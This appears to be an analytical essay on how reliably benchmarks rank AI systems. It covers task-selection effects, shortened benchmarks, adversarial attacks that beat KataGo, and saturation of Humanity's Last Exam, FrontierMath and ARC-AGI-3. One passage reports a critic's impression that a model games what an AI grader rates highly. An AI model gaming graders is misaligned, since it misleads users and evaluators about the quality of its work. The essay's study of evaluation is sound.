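In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked 55 language models by average score for each possible selection of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks produced six different winners. The order of the top three or top five varied even more, with almost 60 different orders among the 70 selections.

They found that the winner varied more among image models. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark has 19 tasks in three groups, which cover ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene. Of the 32 models compared, a different one won each group. Twelve models won at least one of the 19 tasks, and 20 won at least one of the 171 possible pairs of tasks.

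Their results for Long Range Arena, a test of how well models handle long inputs, show how much can depend on one task:

| Tasks averaged | Winner |
|---|---|
| Text only | Linear Transformer |
| Retrieval only | Sparse Transformer |
| Nested lists only | Reformer |
| Images only | Sparse Transformer |
| Paths only | Performer |
| All five | BigBird |
| All except text | BigBird |
| All except retrieval | BigBird |
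| All except nested lists | Sparse Transformer |
| All except paths | Transformer |

BigBird has the best average over the five tasks, although it doesn't come first on any of them. Dropping either the nested-list task or the path task puts another model ahead. Dehghani and colleagues name the winner for 26 of the 31 possible selections of these tasks, and seven of the eleven models win at least once.

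These models are old, and counting winners can exaggerate the instability. There would also be six winners if one model won 65 of the 70 SuperGLUE selections and five others won one each. The count ignores the size of each lead, and many of the 55 models were variants of the same design, so some of them probably had very similar scores.

The other 49 models never came first, whichever four tasks were used. On average, a single SuperGLUE task put about 82% of pairs of models in the same order as the full score did. In a closer look at ten models, three never reached the top five in any selection that Dehghani and colleagues list. The researchers accept that benchmarks can filter out poor models fairly well. The choice of tasks matters most near the top of the ranking, where people look for the best system.

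### Choosing how to analyse the results

Researchers also have to decide how to measure success and what to do when a method fails to run. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, studied the effect of these decisions by re-analysing a comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients. They varied four things:

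- Data: all 18 of the original data sets, or only those on one side of the median for one of four characteristics, such as the number of patients (nine options).
- Measure of success: the integrated Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities, or the C-index, which only rewards putting patients in the right order of risk (two options).
- Missing results: four rules for filling the gaps when a method failed on some runs.
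- Aggregation: the mean, the median, the mean rank, or the number of data sets on which a method came first (four options).

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each with its own ranking. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and another four came as high as second. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, reached third place even though it ignores all differences between patients. Ten of the methods came last or joint last at least once.

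Each option is plausible. On the Brier score, 0 is perfect and random prediction scores 0.25. Suppose a method fails on half of its runs and averages 0.15 on the others. One rule fills the gaps with 0.15, which treats the failures as irrelevant to quality. Another fills them with 0.25, on the reasoning that a method that doesn't run is no better than guessing. A third moves from 0.15 towards 0.25 in proportion to the share of failures, which gives 0.20. The original study used a threshold, and a method with this many failures gets 0.25.

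Few researchers would try all 288 combinations to make a favourite look good, so Nießl and colleagues also tried a more realistic search. They changed one decision at a time and kept whichever option helped a given method most. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 methods needed at most two changes. Someone who honestly believed in a method could easily make two such changes and find good reasons for both.

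Still, the ranks were not random, and a method called Clinical Only came first or second in about half of the combinations. The measure of success and the choice of data sets caused most of the variation, and once these two were fixed, the rankings usually changed much less. The choice between the two measures can depend on the purpose of the comparison. A doctor who wants to tell patients their chances of survival needs accurate probabilities, while a hospital deciding whom to see first may only need patients ranked by risk. Researchers who state the purpose in advance have much less freedom to choose a convenient measure. A claim that one system is better at everything has no particular purpose, so researchers testing it can't choose a measure this way.

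### Smaller tests that preserve the ranking

Research from 2026 seems to point the other way, finding that much shorter tests can give nearly the same ranking as long ones. The aim is to make testing cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) estimates that running a typical AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) through a collection of such benchmarks costs about $800 in fees.

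Ndzomga's solution is to keep only the tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of their attempts. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, can't show which agent is better. A standard measure of how much a task reveals about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 0.25 when half of the attempts succeed, 0.21 when 30% do and 0.09 when 10% do. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which covered work such as programming, web browsing and customer service.

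To test the rule, Ndzomga selected tasks using some agents' results and then used those tasks to rank other agents. Some of these were newer, and others ran in a harness not used in the selection. Changing the harness makes the test demanding because it can alter a model's score enormously, as it did on one ARC-AGI-3 puzzle. Ndzomga compared the rankings from the short tests with those from the full benchmarks using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the seven benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.94, and the lowest was 0.87. For random selections of the same size, it fell as low as 0.54.

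The gap between 0.87 and 0.54 makes random selection look worse than it is. Ndzomga drew 100 random selections for each condition, while the mid-range rule gives only one for each set of earlier results, so random selection had many more chances to produce a low correlation. It averaged about 0.88 over the same seven benchmarks, not far below the rule's 0.94. On an eighth benchmark, SciCode, which had only four tasks of medium difficulty, the rule's correlation was 0.74. Including SciCode lowers the rule's mean to 0.91.

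A high rank correlation doesn't contradict the results of Dehghani and colleagues, because it describes the whole ranking and they were counting winners. Suppose a short test ranks 20 agents in the same order as the full benchmark, except that the winner drops to sixth and the next five agents each move up a place. The rank correlation is still 0.98. A test can therefore be very good at telling strong agents from weak ones and still rank the wrong agent first.

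The short tests predicted ranks better than scores. Ndzomga argues that rankings are also easier to defend, because a flaw that adds the same amount to every score, or multiplies every score by the same factor, doesn't change the order. That is true of flaws that affect all agents in the same way, but other flaws can change the order. For example, a harness may suit one model much better than another, or a faulty marking scheme may accept one agent's mistakes and reject another's correct answers.

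### Why the stability stops at the edge of the pool

All of Ndzomga's correlations compare a short test with the full benchmark, which includes the short test's tasks, so part of the agreement is automatic. For example, Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, and the rule keeps about 39. Even if success on one task were unrelated to success on any other, scores on 39 random tasks would have a correlation of about √(39/89), or 0.66, with scores on all 89. The actual correlation was 0.98, so success on different tasks is related, but comparing the 39 with the other 50 would be a fairer test.

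This overlap matters much less in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026). Gusev and Zaytsev describe each data set by measurable features, such as its size, and use them to choose a small but varied selection without first running all the models. With their best method, five of 112 time-series data sets gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the full one. The overlap alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.21, so this is good evidence that the 112 data sets rank models in similar ways. The approach worked less well for recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, where careful selection from 30 data sets was hardly better than random choice.

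Gusev and Zaytsev define success as reproducing the ranking on the full collection, and leave the wider population of possible data sets out of scope. That is a sensible aim for saving money, but if the full collection has no nursing tasks, a short version that reproduces its ranking perfectly provides no more information about nursing than the full collection did. To support a claim about other domains, someone would have to choose tasks from one domain and predict the ranking in another. Ndzomga had benchmarks for both programming and customer service, but compared each short test only with its own full version.

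The stability can also decrease over time. When agents suddenly improve, tasks that were moderately difficult become easy, and the short test no longer distinguishes between the best agents. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and reselecting the tasks if the correlation drops below 0.75.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Dropping tasks from a benchmark can reveal only the weaknesses that the remaining tasks test. A researcher looking for a counterexample can instead follow Popper's advice and design the test that the leading system seems most likely to fail. In a two-player game, this means finding the opponent that seems most likely to beat the system.

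In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this for Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo combines a neural network's judgement of each position with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is usually measured in visits per move, roughly how many times the program explores a possible line of play. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

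Researchers trained a program, called an adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the KataGo network's response to any position, but not to the network's internal settings. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A beginner would lose nearly every game against KataGo at full strength, so the adversary first played early versions that did no searching and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

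The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, but it did so by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it couldn't lose in this way, and trained a second adversary. This one found a weakness that was much harder to dismiss as a technicality, and which was also present in the original KataGo:

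| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would need over an hour for each move on a very good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

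The adversary otherwise plays Go badly. The results therefore form a cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs who would have no chance against a professional beat the adversary.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur.

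Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat, since both programs are stronger than any human in ordinary play.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

A human player can easily learn to avoid the trap, so it should be possible to teach KataGo to avoid it too. In December 2022, its developers began setting up 0.08% of its practice games with the attack already under way. Before long, the adversary won none of 50 games against a newer KataGo using 32 visits. But after training against the newer versions, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

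Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. The Go programs known to have the weakness probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

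Each defence eventually lost many games to a new attacker:

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
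| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More training and more search still made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds of training, it usually beat all the attackers it had already met. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. According to the project's website, another attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. But KataGo remained vulnerable to attacks that differed only slightly from those it had practised against.

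Tseng and colleagues conclude that if strong Go programs can't be made reliable in such a well-defined game, it will probably be even harder to make AI systems reliable in the wider world. This is plausible, but their explanation of the programs' weakness gives some reason to doubt it. Because changing the network didn't remove the weakness, they suspect it comes from self-play, in which a program learns only against opponents that play as it does. If so, the Go results may have little bearing on systems that learn mainly from human writing. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. However, Tseng and colleagues cite separate evidence that image classifiers and language models fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.

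One obstacle to better defences is the amount of computing needed to find attacks, which was 18 times the amount used for defensive training in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs less computing. It searches directly for a varied collection of situations in which trained agents do badly, instead of training an opponent. Because it doesn't depend on how the agents work, researchers could use it to look for weaknesses in very different systems.

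### Typical opponents and every opponent

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player can do very well against most opponents and still be easy to beat. Suppose 90% of players always choose scissors and the other 10% always choose paper. Someone who always chooses rock wins 90% of games against this population, but loses every game to the players who choose paper. Someone who chooses at random can't be exploited, but wins only a third of games against anyone. In a league of these players, rock would therefore finish far ahead.

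Average performance depends on how often a player meets each opponent, so it has the same weakness as an average over tasks. Worst-case performance depends only on the opponent that does best against the player. Game theorists call that opponent's strategy a best response. The player's exploitability is how much more a best response earns than it would against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a game as large as Go, but every successful attack sets a lower bound on it. A failed attack is much less informative, because a different attacker might succeed.

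Ratings don't capture this. The Elo system, which many games use, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. If someone rated the adversary only on its games against KataGo, it would appear to be the strongest Go player in the world by a wide margin, and its rating would predict easy wins over the amateurs who beat it.

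More ordinary games might never have revealed the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Hardly any of these players were trying to make KataGo build rings, so its record against them was a poor guide to how it would do against the adversary. The checkers proof doesn't have this limitation, because it covers every move an opponent could make.

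So KataGo is far better at Go than people who play in the usual way, but it isn't better than everyone, because Pelrine usually beat it. The first, more limited claim is well supported, and it is probably enough for someone who wants help analysing ordinary games. A bank choosing a system to detect fraud can't ignore opponents who study the system's weaknesses, so deliberate traps matter there, even though some people will say they shouldn't count. The bank may be better served by a system with slightly lower average performance and a much better worst case.

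## What happened to tests presented as final

A benchmark becomes less useful as AI systems improve. More of them score near the top, until the test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best ones. Three recent tests used extremely hard or completely unfamiliar problems in an attempt to delay this.

| Test | Launch | Best score at or near launch | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only questions | January 2025 | 13.4% | 61.4% |
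| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.3% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

### Humanity's Last Exam

Leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, when the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI began collecting harder questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* gives this as the reason for the project, because saturated benchmarks lose "their utility as a measurement tool".

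The organisers had contributors first put each new question to several leading models of the time. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models couldn't answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to about 6,000. The organisers and other experts then approved 2,500 for the public exam, along with a private set for checking whether developers have tuned a model to the public questions.

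Many of the questions are very specialised. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of Hebrew pronunciation. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up only 9%. The organisers emphasised mathematics because they believe it tests reasoning that is useful in many academic fields.

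Removing the questions that a model answers correctly lowers that model's score on the final test. Suppose models A and B each answer half of 1,000 draft questions correctly, and A's successes are unrelated to B's. If the organisers discard the 500 questions that A got right, B will still answer about half of the remaining 500 correctly, while A will answer none, even though the two did equally well on the full set. In practice A would get a few right on a second attempt, because models don't always give the same answer. The *Nature* paper gives this as the reason for the low but non-zero early scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for OpenAI's o1. It also warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

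Part of any later model's lead over those early ones may therefore come from the filter. But the filter can't explain the progress among models released after the exam. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on all 2,500 questions, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning test, reported a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard in February 2026. On the text-only questions, the best score has since reached 61.4%. In their preprint, Phan and colleagues had considered it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so scores on the leaderboard rose somewhat more slowly than that.

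Mathematics has even more weight in the text-only set. *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a method for scientific reasoning, counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158, or 45%. If a system scored 13.4% in every subject and then learned to answer every mathematics question, its overall score would rise to about 53% without improvement in any other subject. Real progress was probably less lopsided, but the overall score alone doesn't show how it was spread across subjects.

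In the published paper, the organisers say that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers. They keep their warning about autonomous research and say that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI either. They also hope the exam will speed up the move to more open-ended tests. The abstract of the *Nature* version no longer calls the exam "final", and the paper uses the abbreviation HLE instead of the full name.

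A score of 61.4% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but by November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which explains how the company compares models, listed the original exam as a legacy test. The company's main index now uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Tier 4 is the hardest part, with problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model may reason at length and run its own programs before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

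| System | Score on Tier 4 | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The counts were calculated from the percentages and the number of private problems. The first score comes from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025), and the next two come from Epoch AI. The last comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), published by the technology site QbitAI. According to QbitAI, Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

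Epoch AI changed the set of problems before the last of these results. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 had errors; Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven.

However, the errors explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 private ones, and nobody could have got any of them marked right, o4-mini solved only three of the 29 sound problems, or about 10%. The errors could have had a much larger effect on the best possible score, since a perfect mathematician would have scored 60% on the old set under the same assumption. Some of the errors were probably less serious, so the real limit was higher, but nobody could have known how high until someone found them.

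Another possible explanation is that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has seen some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the company had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI didn't consider the difference statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the company had trained the model on the answers. Astra is a different model and would need its own comparison.

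Epoch AI had also run earlier models repeatedly to estimate how much of FrontierMath they could solve. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. This was reasonable evidence that more attempts by the same models wouldn't help much, but it was a poor guide to the next generation, which solved nearly everything in the hardest tier.

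### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 as a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills. The solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but used rules that are harder to find by trying many simple possibilities. Some puzzles, for instance, combine several rules or make one depend on the context.

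ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games. A player has to explore the game, work out how it behaves, identify the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first two versions gave solvers all the relevant information at the start, so they couldn't test whether a system could determine what to look for.

The ARC Prize Foundation evaluated GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, which the foundation published on the same day:

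| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The widely quoted 99.9% is the best of six results, which average 98.3%.

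Many people compared that 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage made this comparison without a warning. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. It would also be fair to compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's score when Sol has similar help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations had tripled its score. If the same improvement applied to the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%. Astra is well ahead either way, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the software.

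There is a case for each harness. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems odd to deny a model that memory. But if each company supplies its own memory system, the ranking compares those systems as well as the models, and the differences between models may even disappear. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's unverified claim about its own product, but if it is right, two models that are far apart in the Standard harness score almost the same once both have enough help.

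### OpenAI's claim and ARC Prize's answer

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model reached the ceiling of both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4. The English version also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". His comparison with humans is limited to that benchmark.

ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but declines to call it AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which many real situations lack. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test in the Standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% falls well short of that.

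The foundation made this reservation before it saw the result. It also admits that one of its predictions failed. It had expected machines to need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games, but in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Both the timing and the admission count against the possible complaint that the foundation will always find another reason to say no.

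The series also resembles the search for counterexamples that Popper recommended, since the foundation uses each new version to look for tasks that people can do and the leading systems can't. If it tried hard and could no longer find such tasks, that would be better evidence of generality than a high score on any one version. So far it has always found some. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, leading models scored under 1%, though they had done well on the earlier puzzles.

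This low starting point is weaker evidence against claims of general ability than it looks, because test makers look for tasks that current systems fail. Scores on a new test therefore start near zero almost by design. They show that systems still had weaknesses that people could find, but give little idea of how common those weaknesses were. Astra's later success shows that these weaknesses weren't permanent.

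### Why a saturated test can't rank systems

Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, so a future system that solves all 41 would beat it on only one. If the two systems were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of winning a single problem on which they differed. For a result that equal systems would produce less than 5% of the time, the new system would have to solve at least five problems that Astra failed and fail none that Astra solved (a chance of 1 in 32). One run of each system on Tier 4 therefore can't establish that the new one is better, however large the difference between them.

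Ndzomga's measure of how much a task reveals, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, leads to the same conclusion. Its maximum is 0.25, but at a success rate of 97.6% it is only about 0.02.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as scores approach 100%. If 3% of the stored answers are wrong, a system that is always right scores 97%. A higher score is a bad sign, since the system must have given some of the same wrong answers, perhaps after learning them from a leaked copy.

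The scoring rule can cap scores even when systems continue to improve. In the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline on average. The ARC-AGI-3 formula squares the ratio of human moves to machine moves, so a system that used half as many moves as the human baseline would score 400% without a cap. Because the overall score can't exceed 100%, it can't distinguish a system that barely beats the human baseline from one that needs a tenth of the moves, though the move counts still can.

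METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates how long a task has to be before a model succeeds only half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, has no fixed maximum, but METR has to estimate it from the tasks it has. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current collection, because few of the tasks are that long.

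For example, if a collection has only five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model succeeds on three, its true success rate on such tasks could easily be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The horizon could be well below 16 hours or far above it, and hundreds of extra one-hour tasks would barely narrow the estimate. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

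Another way to separate strong systems is to require more than one success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 544 elementary questions in families of four. One example is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they have to succeed every time across a family, their average falls to 85.8% and their scores spread out, from 80.5% to 92.4%.

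Much of the drop is arithmetic. A model that succeeds 97% of the time will get four out of four about 89% of the time if its mistakes are independent. The stricter rule is still useful because it magnifies small differences and because someone who relies on a system every day cares about rare mistakes. The rule won't prevent saturation forever. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models made significant progress on the questions in the six months before the launch, and invites the public to submit new ones that models still get wrong.

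A capability index can also extend the scale by combining easy tests with harder ones, but measuring the best systems still requires a test they haven't saturated.

### Testing beyond the people who write the tests

Every question in Humanity's Last Exam has an answer that somebody knew when the organisers approved it. But nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and hardly anyone could answer both the question about the hummingbird and the one about Hebrew syllables. *ReThinker* reports that human experts average over 90% on the exam, which makes sense only if each expert answers questions in their own field. A machine that scored 90% on the whole exam would know more than any individual contributor.

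But the system wouldn't have shown that it could do anything that the contributors couldn't do between them. If it gave a better answer than the stored one, it would lose the mark. This has already happened in a small way. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports problems with two Tier 4 questions in January 2026. In one case, the fault was in Epoch AI's marking program, and models including GPT-5.2 Pro had been right. People could recognise this once they looked, but a system further ahead of its examiners might give correct answers that they can't recognise.

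A competition doesn't need a stored answer. KataGo's programmers could find out that it beat professionals without knowing the best move. Similarly, anyone can count moves in ARC-AGI-3 without knowing the shortest solution. Both methods depend on clear rules for what counts as success, which a contract or a business plan doesn't have.

For that kind of work, test makers increasingly use other AI models as judges. Artificial Analysis has one benchmark of long business projects in which a judge from a panel of three models compares two reports and picks the one with the better analysis. The company turns these preferences into Elo ratings, which have no natural maximum. But a judge may not recognise the better report if both are more sophisticated than anything it could write, and then systems will do well by producing what the judge prefers. Zvi Mowshowitz describes this danger in *Astra 6.2's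 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where he complains that Astra 6.2 seems very good at going after what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression of one model.

Even comparing an answer with a stored one takes some judgement. An AI model marks the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and Scale AI notes that a different judge or prompt could change the result in borderline cases, such as when an answer is slightly imprecise. This is a much smaller problem, because the judge doesn't have to solve the question.

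### What machine-checked proofs can settle

Mathematics offers a better solution, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 unsolved ones for their importance and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

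The examiners therefore don't need to know the answer or even understand the proof. A correct solution solves a problem that no mathematician was known to have solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

These results are at the bottom of the scale, where ranking models is as hard as it is at the top. The four models with no solutions are tied, though they may differ considerably in ability. Astra's lead of two problems isn't significant by the coin-toss standard, because if it and another model were equally able and only one of them solved each problem, Astra would get both a quarter of the time. Extra attempts give better evidence that its successes weren't luck. Across all its attempts, it solved one of the two problems six times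 out of six and the other four times out of four. It solved three other problems at least once, but Epoch AI doesn't count them in the score because those attempts had larger budgets and varied setups. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. When others translated it into Lean, it grew to 1.2 million lines, mainly because they also had to prove a deep theorem that the original cited but Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model could therefore make a major discovery, run out of money while translating it and score zero. No one knows the highest possible score either, because some of the 68 problems may be out of reach for any system with a realistic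 budget.

The checker can also confirm only that a proof is valid for the statement entered into it. An existing project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18. Epoch AI says that these translations have passed its initial review, but that its staff aren't Lean experts and errors may remain. If a translation made a problem easier, a valid proof might not solve the original problem. Lean may also have bugs, though Epoch AI expects them to produce false successes very rarely. Checking 68 short statements is still far less work than checking every long proof that a model submits.

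A valid proof may also fail to help people understand why the result is true or what to do with it. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reports Alexander Gerko's worry that there are already too few mathematicians to process the results AI systems produce. This hardly matters for ranking systems, since a solved problem counts whether or not anyone has read the solution. It matters more for judging which results are important, and the need for that judgement is why Bloom had to choose the problems.

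The benchmark will become harder to interpret as people publish solutions and new models learn from them, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends. It also warns against treating the 68 problems as a sample of all mathematics, which is much wider than Erdős's interests. Outside mathematics and some kinds of programming, there is usually no precise statement to prove in Lean, for example when a nurse has to decide whether a patient is well enough to go home.

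## Whether scores in different domains rise together

The best argument for drawing general conclusions from a finite number of tests is that systems that do well in one domain tend to do well in others. A good deal of data supports this pattern.

### Correlations and the general factor

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. At that correlation, if the models' scores follow a bell curve, two random models will finish in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time, compared with 50% if the benchmarks were unrelated.

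Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, although one passage of Epoch AI's explanation swaps the two figures. By the same calculation, the chance that two benchmarks rank a pair of systems in the same order falls only from about 80% within a category to 75% between categories.

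In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described a similar pattern in people, in which pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a single general factor, which he called *g*. Factor analysis splits each test score into a part that depends on the general factor and a part specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and nothing else in common, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

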